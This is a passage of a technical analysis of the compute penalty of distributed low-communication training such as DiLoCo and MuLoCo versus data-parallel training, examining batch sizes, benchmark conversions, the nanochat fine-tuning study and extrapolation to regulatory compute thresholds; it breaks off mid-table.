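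Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, explains why data-parallel training has a best batch size at all. He replaces the token term of the Chinchilla formula with two terms, one for the batch size b and one for the number of steps K:

L = E + A/N^α + P/b^p + Q/K^q

With a fixed token budget D = b × K, a larger batch shrinks the third term by reducing noise and enlarges the fourth by leaving fewer steps. The best batch size balances the two and grows as D^(q/(p+q)). Fitted to a large public collection of AdamW runs, the formula gives a best batch of about 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. Other studies found exponents from 0.38 to 0.69. Batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range around the optimum waste at most 5% of the compute.

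Comparing the two methods at the same large batch size therefore favours DiLoCo, because that batch may be several times too big for data-parallel training but close to ideal for DiLoCo with eight copies. If the shared batch is large enough, DiLoCo with eight copies beats the data-parallel baseline and the multiplier rises above 1. Comparing the best run of each method at 2.4 billion parameters instead gives DiLoCo a penalty of 1.25.

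In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10.25 billion tokens, with a global batch of 2 million tokens for every method. The best data-parallel batch for that budget is about 300,000 tokens by Schaipp's formula, nearly seven times smaller. With AdamW as the inner optimiser, eight copies had a loss 1.7% above the data-parallel run, a penalty of about 1.4 under the plain power law. That is close to the penalty in the sweep by Charles and colleagues at 550 million parameters. A baseline with a smaller batch would probably have reached a lower loss and made the penalty larger.

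Part of DiLoCo's loss comes from dividing the batch and would remain even if the copies never drifted apart. In a smaller experiment with 178 million parameters, Belilovsky and colleagues merged the copies after every step by plain averaging. Eight copies with AdamW still ended 1.8% above the data-parallel loss, compared with 2.5% when they merged every 30 steps. Most of the gap was therefore present without any drift, though the split between the two causes is approximate because the runs also used different outer steps.

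Dividing the batch also makes each copy's AdamW running average of squared gradients noisier. Belilovsky and colleagues compensate by raising β₂, which sets the length of the average, so that it covers the same number of tokens as before. With eight copies, their rule raises β₂ from 0.99 to about 0.9987, which lengthens the half-life from 69 steps to about 550. All the methods they tested improved with this adjustment. Charles and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.99 throughout, so their penalties for many copies may be somewhat too high, which would make DiLoCo look worse than it is.

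### Training for longer

Developers often train a model on far more than the standard 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. To test whether DiLoCo still works well with more tokens, Charles and colleagues trained models on 1, 4 and 16 times the standard budget, with up to four copies of the model. The largest budget for the 2.4-billion-parameter model was 768 billion tokens. They switched from C4 to the larger Dolma dataset for training but still measured loss on C4, and they kept the batch sizes and learning rates that had worked best at the standard budget.

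At each budget, the methods' curves of loss against compute were nearly parallel on a logarithmic scale, with one-copy DiLoCo slightly ahead of the rest. The method affected loss much less than model size or training length did. This is good evidence that DiLoCo does not break down in a long run. It is weaker evidence about the multiplier, because a 1% difference in loss corresponds to 23% of the compute on the plain power law but would barely show on a chart whose losses vary mainly with model size. The test also did not include DiLoCo with eight copies, which had the largest gap in the main sweep.

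Keeping the old settings for the longer runs probably helped DiLoCo. By Schaipp's formula, the best data-parallel batch is nearly five times larger with 16 times the tokens, but the baseline kept its original batch. The DiLoCo runs with two and four copies started with larger batches, so they may have been closer to the best size for a long run. Their own best batch may have grown too, which would reduce this advantage. Re-tuning both methods at 16 times the budget would show whether the old settings favored DiLoCo, but it would take a lot of compute.

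Even if the gap stayed the same in percentage terms, closing it would take proportionally more tokens at larger budgets. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla constants, a 2.4-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 times the tokens to close a 1% gap at the standard budget. At 16 times that budget it needs about twice the tokens, because by then it has already gained most of the benefit of extra text.

### Stopping early

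The falling learning rate made the 2023 DiLoCo curves hard to interpret at step 32,000, and it causes the same problem in later experiments. In the runs by Charles and colleagues, the rate rose for 1,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to 5% of its peak. Halfway through, it was at about half its peak, or about ten times its final value. The weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, also depended on the planned number of steps, so a run stopped halfway differs in both learning rate and weight decay from a run planned to be that length.

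Stopping early can therefore bias the multiplier in either direction. Comparing a finished distributed run with an unfinished baseline makes the penalty look too small, as in Nesov's estimate for OpenDiLoCo. If both runs stop early, the penalty may look too large, because DiLoCo sometimes catches up late in training. This probably happens because the distance between copies after a few local steps is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the copies drift less as it falls.

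Douillard and colleagues saw a gap close in this way when they varied the text each site received. Training progressed faster at first when sites had random shares of C4 than when each had its own cluster of similar pages. By the end, the perplexities with eight sites were 15.08 and 15.02. A researcher who stopped early would have reported a penalty from uneven data that was absent in the finished models.

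According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 2020 scaling advice from Kaplan and colleagues was wrong because they extrapolated from early training instead of finished runs. The safest design gives every run its own schedule and, if the multiplier will be interpolated between single-site baselines, trains baselines of several lengths to completion.

### Two ways to pay the penalty

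A developer can make up lost quality by training the same model on more tokens, or by training a larger model on more tokens. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is a convenient example. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calculates that almost exactly this combination is best for its amount of compute when the text is C4. With the original constants, the Chinchilla formula gives

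L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

where the terms are the irreducible loss, the part due to limited model size and the part due to limited tokens. More tokens shrink only the last term, which is about 8% of the loss. If the distributed model's loss is further above the single-site loss than that, no amount of text will close the gap at this model size.

The re-fitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues lower that ceiling. They give a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97, of which the token term is only 3.8%. Under the original constants, a 70-billion-parameter model appears to have too little training text, and the best size for this amount of compute is 40 billion parameters. The table uses the re-fit because it agrees better with the C4 result. The table shows how many times more compute the distributed run would need to catch up, assuming the percentage gap stays the same as the run grows.

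| Gap in loss | More tokens, same model | Larger model, same tokens | Larger model and more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| 3% | 69 | 42 | 14 |
| 5% | Impossible | Impossible | About 260 |

(These figures are slightly higher than the penalty as defined earlier, which matches a single-site run to the distributed model's quality. For a 1% gap, that penalty is about 1.9.)

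Relying on extra tokens alone hardly changes the compute needed to close a 1% loss gap, but it takes a very large amount of compute to close a gap of 2% or more this way. The OpenDiLoCo run that merged every 500 steps had a gap of about 2.5%. Closing a gap that size here with extra tokens alone would take about 18 times the tokens, or 26 trillion. The true number is probably higher, because *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models in extremely long runs keep learning, but more slowly than scaling laws predict.

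Growing the model and the token budget together takes less compute because it shrinks both terms. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* shows that the two should grow at about the same rate, because the best number of tokens per parameter depends on compute only through the difference between α and β, and these exponents are nearly equal. To make up a 1% gap, the developer would train a model with about 102 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. A larger model may also have a smaller gap, if the trend in the sweep by Charles and colleagues continues.

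However, every site has to hold the larger model. Douillard and colleagues count three stored numbers per parameter for data-parallel training with AdamW and five for DiLoCo, which also keeps the shared model and the outer momentum. DiLoCo therefore needs two thirds more memory. Streaming DiLoCo can move most of the extra numbers to ordinary computer memory, which cuts the increase to about 2% for a model of 100 billion parameters. Each site still has to hold the other three numbers per parameter, so a group whose sites have no spare memory can't choose a larger model without adding chips at each site.

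### When fresh text runs out

The calculations above assume that every extra token is new. Training on a repeated token takes as many FLOP as training on a new one but usually improves the model less. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore treats the number of distinct tokens and the number processed as separate quantities. None of the Chinchilla runs repeated text, so the two numbers are equal in every run, and the Chinchilla formula can't be used to estimate the value of repeated tokens. Charles and colleagues leave the effect of limited data on DiLoCo to future work.

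A shortage of fresh tokens affects the distributed run first, because it needs more compute to reach the same loss. Suppose a group has 1.4 trillion fresh tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, and a single site reaches the target loss after one pass. A distributed run that ends with a 1% higher loss would need about 3.2 trillion tokens to catch up, or 2.3 times as many. That factor is a minimum, because 1.8 trillion of the tokens would be repeats. The group could instead train a model 2.2 times larger, with about 155 billion parameters, on the same text.

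Sites that hold different text can ease the shortage by pooling it, and the experiment with clustered pages suggests that uneven shares do little harm. As with Covenant-72B's newer text, the benefit comes from the data and should not count toward the multiplier, so a fair baseline should use the same text even if the single site could not have obtained it.

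## Loss, benchmark scores and performance after fine-tuning

Most of the multipliers so far compare runs that reach the same loss, meaning they predict held-out text equally well. Regulators care more about abilities, such as writing working code or answering chemistry exam questions. Developers also fine-tune most models after pretraining, in a shorter round of training on conversations and worked answers. If distributed training harms the resulting abilities more than it harms the loss, a loss-based multiplier understates the damage.

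### The case for loss and the case against

Loss can be measured precisely with little compute because every token of the held-out text contributes to the average. It also responds to small changes in compute, as a variant of Google's scavenging experiment shows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes this variant, which kept the number of steps fixed and used spare chips to enlarge the batch during half of them. The runs therefore used up to 2.5 times the original compute on the same 2-billion-parameter model.

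| Compute | Data-parallel: change in loss | Data-parallel: text average | DiLoCo: change in loss | DiLoCo: text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | – | 60.1 | – | 60.6 |
| 1.125x | −0.22% | 60.7 | −0.17% | 61.0 |
| 1.25x | −0.47% | 60.9 | −0.42% | 61.3 |
| 1.5x | −0.79% | 60.8 | −0.78% | 61.1 |
| 2.5x | −1.41% | 52.3 | −1.30% | 60.8 |

The loss fell with every increase in compute, while the text average barely changed after the first increase. The score of 52.3 is from the data-parallel run with the lowest loss. The Google team does not explain it, and a failed evaluation or a mistake in the table seems more likely than a real effect. When the team instead kept compute equal, the data-parallel losses stayed within 0.07% of the original run's.

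The main argument against using loss is that it averages over all of the text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Solving a maths problem may depend on a few tokens that hardly affect the average, so two models can have the same loss and different skills. Loss on web pages is also a poor predictor of how well a model will respond to fine-tuning, which can change its abilities greatly, as Davidson and colleagues found with instruction tuning.

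### The nanochat study

The strongest evidence that DiLoCo might harm a model in ways that loss does not reveal comes from a small experiment. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) added DiLoCo to nanochat and compared the result with the standard data-parallel version. Nanochat is Andrej Karpathy's open-source program of about 8,000 lines that trains a chatbot from start to finish in under four hours on eight GPUs, for around $100.

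They used nanochat's reference model, with about 550 million parameters, and gave each of eight GPUs its own copy. The copies merged every 100 steps during pretraining and every 30 steps afterwards. The global batch was about 524,000 tokens, so each copy processed about 66,000 per step. Training had three stages:

1. Pretraining on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
2. Mid-training on conversations, with some multiple-choice questions and maths problems mixed in.
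3. Supervised fine-tuning on more conversations, science questions and maths problems.

One model used data-parallel training for all three stages, and another used DiLoCo. A hybrid model used DiLoCo for pretraining and data-parallel training for the other two stages.

In pretraining, the DiLoCo loss curve was smooth but ended 0.15 to 0.20 above the data-parallel one. On CORE, a combined benchmark for models that have only been pretrained, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 and the data-parallel model scored 0.207. The gap was much wider after the later stages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and ARC-Easy (school science questions).

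| Stage | Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Data-parallel | 33.0 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 41.3 |
| Mid-training | DiLoCo | 25.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 24.6 |
| Mid-training | Hybrid | 25.1 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Data-parallel | 33.0 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning | DiLoCo | 24.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Hybrid | 24.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 24.7 |

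MMLU questions have four options and ARC-Easy questions nearly always do, so random guessing scores about 25%. Both models with DiLoCo pretraining scored at about that level on these tests, even after fine-tuning. Switching to data-parallel training after pretraining didn't help, and the resulting hybrid model scored lower than the all-DiLoCo model on GSM8K and HumanEval.

Some of these differences could be noise. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the fine-tuned data-parallel model solved about 12 and the DiLoCo model 10. On GSM8K, which has 1,319, they solved about 74 and 59, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The gaps on MMLU and ARC-Easy are far too large to be due to chance.

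### Why the scores collapsed

Acker and colleagues suggest that the cause is "representation drift", in which the copies' internal encodings of words and ideas move apart during long stretches of local training. Averaging the copies would then give a model that still predicts the next token well, but whose internal states no longer fit together. The hybrid run is their main evidence that later training cannot repair the damage. They also suggest that infrequent merging may produce models that still predict the next token well but transfer badly to new tasks. They did not measure the models' internal representations, so both ideas remain hypotheses.

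The argument for hidden damage depends on the pretraining losses being close, and they were not. Acker and colleagues call DiLoCo's loss competitive in their summary, but in their results they write that the gap "appears substantial" and limits the later stages. They say the gap matches earlier findings, but it is three to four times larger than in the sweep by Charles and colleagues, where eight copies at 550 million parameters had a loss only 0.045 above the data-parallel loss. If the data-parallel loss was between 2.5 and 3.0, the nanochat gap of 0.15 to 0.20 corresponds to a compute penalty of roughly 3 to 5 under the plain power law, compared with 1.42 at this size in the sweep.

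A simpler explanation is therefore that DiLoCo pretraining produced a model too weak to learn the later tasks. The hybrid run cannot distinguish this from representation drift, since a poor pretrained model would stay poor under either explanation. A control run could distinguish them by pretraining a data-parallel model with less compute, so that it ended at DiLoCo's loss, and then putting it through the same two later stages. If that model also ended up guessing, the loss gap would explain the collapse. If it scored 33% on MMLU, DiLoCo would have done some damage that loss does not measure. At nanochat's prices, this run would probably cost less than $100.

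Poor tuning could explain the large loss gap. Acker and colleagues took the merge interval and outer settings from the published scaling study and report no search of their own. That study used AdamW between merges, whereas nanochat also uses Muon. Charles and colleagues also found that the best inner learning rate grows with the number of copies, M, roughly as M^0.29. Eight copies therefore need a rate about 1.8 times higher than one copy does, and a rate chosen for data-parallel training would be too low. The outer step may also differ from its description, which is Nesterov momentum, because the update rule printed in the nanochat paper is ordinary momentum. This could be a simplification in the write-up.

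The merge interval is a less likely cause, because Charles and colleagues found that loss rose only modestly when the interval increased from 30 to 300 steps.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* also suggests that disagreement between copies is not enough to cause a collapse. The changes that different copies made between merges were almost perpendicular, so most of what each copy changed had no counterpart in the others, but the models still learned normally. The merging method did affect benchmark scores. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, plain averaging gave an average of 28.2 on image benchmarks, while averaging the length and direction of the updates separately, except in the model's word-embedding table, gave 33.6.

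The nanochat model's small size probably made the effect worse, because the loss gap between DiLoCo and data-parallel training shrinks as models grow. Acker and colleagues expect the effect to remain noticeable in larger models, but they leave testing this to others.

### Benchmark scores in larger studies

Charles and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (sentence completion), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and ARC-Easy. With one model copy, DiLoCo scored higher than data-parallel training in nearly all settings, and the advantage often grew with batch size. With two copies, it scored higher on HellaSwag at large batch sizes, even for fairly small models.

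These results show no sign that DiLoCo lowers benchmark scores without raising the loss. But they are limited evidence against the nanochat result, because none of the models was fine-tuned. The comparisons at large batch sizes also favour DiLoCo, which tolerates large batches better. Charles and colleagues call ARC-Easy "quite noisy" and leave scaling laws for benchmark scores to future work.

Google's 2026 experiments with eight copies cover larger models and more tests. The table gives the average scores on seven text and seven image benchmarks, again before fine-tuning.

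| Model and token budget | Text: data-parallel | Text: DiLoCo | Images: data-parallel | Images: DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

DiLoCo matched data-parallel training on text at 5 billion parameters and above, but did worse on images at all three sizes. The Google team describes the overall results as a match, though the consistent gap on images makes a small penalty there seem more likely.

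The team then tested fine-tuning directly, in the closest thing to a replication of the nanochat study. They took 5-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens and fine-tuned each with the same shortened version of the recipe used to fine-tune Gemma 4, Google's open model family. One of the two DiLoCo models had trained through simulated hardware failures.

| Pretraining | MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | GMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | GSM8K | HumanEval |
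|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| DiLoCo with failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

Neither DiLoCo model collapsed. The Google team contrasts this with the nanochat result, where the DiLoCo model was already worse after pretraining. They conclude that DiLoCo has to match data-parallel training in pretraining, because fine-tuning does not close a gap left by pretraining.

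The scores were not exactly equal either. Both DiLoCo models were about three points behind on MMLU-Pro and ahead on GSM8K, by 11.6 and 4.9 points. With only one fine-tuned model per method, it is unclear how much of these gaps is due to chance. The experiment also differs from nanochat in many ways, including a model nine times larger, merges every 24 steps and a better merging method. It shows that fine-tuning can work after DiLoCo pretraining, but not which of these differences made it work here.

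### Turning a benchmark score into compute

A benchmark score converts into a multiplier in the same way as a loss, except that the single-site curve now shows score against compute.

Suppose there are only two single-site runs. The larger used r times as much compute as the smaller and the same amount as the distributed run. Write S_low and S_high for their scores and S for the distributed model's score. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

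m = r^[(S − S_high) / (S_high − S_low)]

Google tested a 2-billion-parameter model with token budgets that included 260 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens, so r = 5. On ARC-Easy, data-parallel training scored 73.2 with the smaller budget and 75.5 with the larger one, and DiLoCo scored 77.0 with the larger one. Dividing DiLoCo's 1.5-point lead by the 2.3 points that data-parallel training gained from the larger budget gives an exponent of 0.65, and 5^0.65 ≈ 2.9. Taken literally, this means DiLoCo made the compute almost three times as effective. The other text benchmarks, tested on the same pair of models, give very different multipliers.

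| Benchmark | Data-parallel, 260 billion tokens | Data-parallel, 1.3 trillion | DiLoCo, 1.3 trillion | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 59.0 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 0.58 |
| BoolQ | 66.1 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 0.85 |
| HellaSwag | 63.1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.2 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.2 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 2.9 |
| PIQA | 76.6 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 3.2 |
| SIQA | 48.1 | 47.6 | 48.7 | None |

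On SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, the data-parallel score fell when the number of tokens increased fivefold. Because the curve slopes downward, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.03 even though DiLoCo scored higher.

The multipliers vary so much because S_high − S_low, the gain from extra compute, is in the denominator. On PIQA, five times the tokens added only 0.7 points, so half a point of noise changes the multiplier by a factor of three. On BoolQ, the same noise changes it by about 14%, because the score rises much faster with compute.

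Averaging the benchmarks helps, but the text average still implies a multiplier of 1.3 and the image average 2.4. In the scavenging experiment, data-parallel runs with equal compute had image averages from 45.9 to 47.0. That 1.1-point difference corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in compute on the flat part of the image curve, between 260 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens, and a factor of 1.3 between 26 and 260 billion tokens.

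Single benchmarks can be even noisier. When Google's team sent updates with 4 bits per number instead of 16, the loss rose by only 0.09%, but the score on MMMU, a test with questions about images, fell from 18.0 to 9.9.

Step-like curves cause a different problem. A small model may guess on a multiple-choice test until it has trained enough to connect what it knows with the answer letters, and then its score climbs quickly. The nanochat models with DiLoCo pretraining scored about 25% on MMLU, which is chance level. Any weaker model would score the same, so the result can only put an upper limit on the multiplier. If the single-site curve climbs from 25% to 33% within one doubling of compute, that limit is about 0.5, and the true value could be 0.4 or 0.04. The fall from 33% to 25% is therefore a poor measure of how much compute DiLoCo wasted.

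Google's fine-tuning results are even harder to convert into compute multipliers. The team fine-tuned models from only one pretraining budget, so there is no curve of score against compute to invert. The direction also depends on the benchmark, since a multiplier based on GSM8K would be above 1 and one based on MMLU-Pro would be below 1.

Pretraining loss is better than benchmark scores for measuring how much slow links degrade training, provided that someone also compares how models with equal pretraining loss perform after fine-tuning. Benchmark scores are more useful for showing abilities that a model's loss would not predict.

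### INTELLECT-1

Large distributed runs usually have no single-site counterpart, so analysts have to judge them by benchmark scores. INTELLECT-1 is the best-documented example at its size. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 independent providers contributed machines for the run, which used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Up to 14 machines, each with eight H100 chips, worked at once in five countries on three continents. The links between them carried 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second.

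Each machine held its own copy of the model. The machines exchanged updates every 100 steps, using 8 bits per number instead of 32, which together cut traffic by a factor of 400. Each exchange took 1 to 7 minutes. Utilisation was 83% with machines spread across continents and 96% with all of them in the United States. A new machine joined every few days, and the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. Training also worked without the pause, but the newcomers' loss briefly jumped, so the team kept the pause as the cautious option.

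Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with models that other developers had trained in ordinary data centres, and describe its performance as comparable to data-parallel training. They did not train a data-parallel model on the same text.

Epoch AI attempted a broader comparison using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimated from the developers' published test results that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time, has a similar score. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the loss of performance from distributed training is modest.

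Equal scores at equal compute suggest a multiplier of about 1, but the two models spent their compute very differently. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 6.7 trillion tokens to use 6 × 10²² FLOP, or more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. Under the published Chinchilla constants, a model of better proportions would reach the same loss with about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. INTELLECT-1 was already close to the best proportions for its compute. If the two models differed in nothing else, the best single-site run would therefore match INTELLECT-1 with about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the multiplier would be about 0.3. (The calculation stretches the formula well beyond the range where it is reliable, but the direction of the correction is not in doubt.)

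The models also differed in other ways. Alibaba trained its model largely for programming, so its score depends on how much weight the index gives to code. The developers also used different training text, which can have a large effect, as Covenant-72B's late jump on MMLU showed. Fine-tuning recipes and test conditions vary between developers, and a model can gain points if its training text contains test questions. Any of these differences could change a score by more than the entire penalty for eight sites, and comparing two finished models cannot separate them from the effect of slow links.

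Even with a matched baseline, the INTELLECT-1 result would be hard to reuse. Machines joined and left throughout the run, so the number of copies kept changing, and a multiplier for the whole run would not correspond to any particular number of sites.

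## Extrapolating to larger models and more sites

Controlled comparisons of distributed and single-site training have used far less compute than the runs that rules address. The largest run in the study by Charles and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 830 times larger, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ is about 8,300 times larger. Their fully tuned runs span a factor of 4,700 in compute, so extrapolating from the largest run to 10²⁶ FLOP covers a wider range than the tuned runs do. They trained eight copies only up to 2.4 billion parameters, so extrapolating those results to 10²⁶ FLOP covers a factor of about 145,000.

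With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with roughly 900 billion parameters. The run might also use many more than eight sites.

### The case for a shrinking penalty

In the abstract of the conference version, Charles and colleagues write that well-tuned DiLoCo scales better with model size than data-parallel training does. To conclude from this that the compute penalty would be negligible at 10²⁶ FLOP, one has to accept four claims:

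1. The loss gap narrowed as models grew, at the sizes tested.
2. Model size caused the narrowing, and not something else that changed with it.
3. A narrower loss gap means a smaller compute penalty.
4. The narrowing continues in much larger models.

The evidence that the gap narrowed as models grew is strong. In the sweep, the gap fell from 3.9% to 1.1% with eight copies and from 2.0% to 0.26% with four, dropping at every increase in size. Charles and colleagues say this holds for every number of copies, but with two copies the gap rose from 0.14% to 0.16% between 335 million and 1.3 billion parameters, a change well within the noise. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* shows the same pattern on different text, with an eight-copy gap of 2.4% at 178 million parameters and 1.6% at 512 million.

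It is less clear that size caused the narrowing, because the larger models also trained on more text and for more steps. The fitted batch sizes imply that the largest eight-copy runs made about ten times as many merges as the smallest. Training length is probably not the main cause, since the gap between methods changed little in runs on up to 16 times the standard token budget. The cause matters for a group that has little memory at each site and trains a small model for a long time, but hardly at all for a run that grows in both size and length.

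Converting a loss gap into compute depends on the irreducible loss. Suppose DiLoCo always leaves a model 4% further from the irreducible loss than data-parallel training would. As models improve, this gap becomes a smaller share of the total loss and seems to vanish. But the compute multiplier needed to close it stays the same, because it depends on the 4%.

### The runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters

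Charles and colleagues trained the two largest models in the study with one, two and four copies, which tests whether the narrowing continues. Their power law for four copies, L = 19.762 / N^0.0992, starts above the data-parallel one but falls faster, so the two cross at around 4 billion parameters. Above that size, four copies should reach a lower loss than data-parallel training.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | Four-copy loss | Measured gap | Gap from the power laws |
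|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.332 | +0.26% | +0.20% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.230 | +0.27% | 0.00% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.096 | +0.29% | −0.36% |

The predicted crossing did not happen. The gap was 0.006 at all three sizes, so it rose slightly as a percentage of the loss. (The paper prints the gap at 4 billion parameters as +0.18%, which does not match the losses it reports. This is probably a copying error, since the two-copy gap at that size is −0.18%.) Interpolating between neighbouring data-parallel runs gives a compute penalty of 1.06 at 2.4 billion parameters and 1.09 at 10 billion.

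This does not prove that the trend has ended. Noise of about 0.14% in each loss makes each gap uncertain by about 0.2%, so it is partly luck that the three gaps are nearly identical. The two larger models also ran with predicted settings. Charles and colleagues tested such predictions by using the smaller models to forecast settings at 2.4 billion parameters. The predicted learning rates were off by about 35% on average with separate formulas and 21% with a single formula. That test extrapolated by a factor of 3.4 in compute, whereas the 10-billion-parameter run extrapolates by a factor of 17.

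Comparisons with one-copy DiLoCo are a little more encouraging. The gap for four copies was still narrowing, though slowly, from 0.65% at 2.4 billion parameters to 0.50% at 4 billion and 0.48% at 10 billion.

The power laws also can't hold indefinitely. At 10²⁶ FLOP, they predict that eight copies would reach a loss 3% below the data-parallel loss, which would be a multiplier of about 1.9. Slow links can't produce such a gain, so the penalty relative to the best single-site run must level off at 1 or above.

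Even the data-parallel power law extrapolates poorly this far. It predicts a loss of 2.02 at 10 billion parameters, but the model reached 2.09. This 3.4% error is equivalent to a factor of two in compute, far more than the distributed-training penalty, though Charles and colleagues consider the losses well predicted, to within a few percentage points, which is fair for planning a training run. The curve with a floor of 0.9, fitted to the seven smaller models, does better, predicting 2.23 and 2.07 for the two larger ones.

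The table shows how much the assumption about the gap matters for eight sites at 10²⁶ FLOP. It starts from the gap of 0.025 (1.1%) at 2.4 billion parameters.

| Assumption | Plain power law | Floor of 0.9 | Published Chinchilla curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes completely | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap stays at 1.1% of the loss | 1.25 | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| Gap stays at 0.025 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The last column deserves the least weight because its floor comes from different text. The four-copy results at 4 and 10 billion parameters look most like the bottom row, where the absolute gap stops shrinking. If eight copies behaved the same way, the penalty would be larger at 10²⁶ FLOP than in the sweep.

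### Larger matched comparisons

Two later experiments went slightly beyond 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and its benchmark scores with eight copies matched those from data-parallel training to within noise. Thérien and colleagues trained six 15-billion-parameter models, each on 305 billion tokens (about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP). They compared data-parallel training with DiLoCo at one and sixteen copies, using both AdamW and Muon.

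MuLoCo, which is DiLoCo with Muon, matched the best baseline with one copy and nearly matched its own single-copy result with sixteen. That is the most favourable result so far for training a large model with many copies. But a loss gap of 0.5% would count as nearly matching, and on the plain power law it is equivalent to about 11% more compute. Thérien and colleagues tuned the settings thoroughly for models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, but extrapolated them at 15 billion.

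They also report that sixteen-copy MuLoCo matched data-parallel AdamW on benchmarks, but AdamW is a weaker baseline than data-parallel Muon. In their tuned runs at 416 million parameters, data-parallel AdamW had a loss of 2.686 and data-parallel Muon had a loss of 2.642, a difference equivalent to about 1.4 times the compute. If Muon keeps that lead at 15 billion parameters, MuLoCo's compute penalty relative to data-parallel Muon would be a factor of about 1.4.

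These runs are still more than 3,000 times smaller than a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Covenant-72B is much larger, but it has no matched baseline, so we can't tell from it whether the gap keeps narrowing.

### From eight sites to ten thousand

Distributed training over the internet could involve thousands of participants, but the sweep stopped at eight copies. Epoch AI reads a penalty of 1.5 at eight sites from the tables by Charles and colleagues and says that, "naively", 10,000 sites would need 6 times as much compute as centralised training. Epoch AI gives no formula, but a power law reproduces the figure. If the penalty for M sites is M^k, then 8^k = 1.5 gives k = ln 1.5 / ln 8 = 0.195, and 10,000^0.195 = 6.0.

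Other readings of the same sweep give different answers. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all the DiLoCo runs:

L = 19.226 × M^0.0116 / N^0.0985

Solving it for compute, as with the data-parallel power law, gives an exponent of 2/0.0985 = 20.3. The penalty is M^(0.0116 × 20.3) = M^0.236, or 1.6 for eight copies and 8.8 for 10,000. The table also includes two estimates that use only the one-copy and eight-copy losses at a single model size.

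| Basis of the power law | 8 copies | 64 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's reading | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Single formula for all sizes | 1.6 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| Losses at 2.4 billion parameters | 1.35 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Losses at 35 million parameters | 2.3 | 5.1 | 37 |

The extrapolation to 10,000 copies raises the eight-copy penalty to the power 4.4, so an error of 10% at eight copies grows to about 50%. The single formula also gives the same penalty at every model size, which contradicts the sweep's main finding. The figure from 2.4 billion parameters is the most relevant of the four to large models, and it is the lowest.

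All four assume that each doubling of the number of copies multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. At 2.4 billion parameters, the factor rose from 1.06 (one copy to two) to 1.08 (two to four) and then 1.18 (four to eight). If it stayed at its four-to-eight value for every later doubling, the penalty at 10,000 copies would be 7.7 instead of 3.8. If it kept rising, the penalty would be higher still.

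### Four formulas for the number of copies

Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for how loss depends on model size and the number of copies. In the table, E is a floor, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants, with α negative. They fitted the formulas to the smaller models and measured their average error in predicting the losses at 2.4 billion parameters.

| Formula | Average error | Effect of more copies | Compute penalty as models grow |
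|---|---|---|---|
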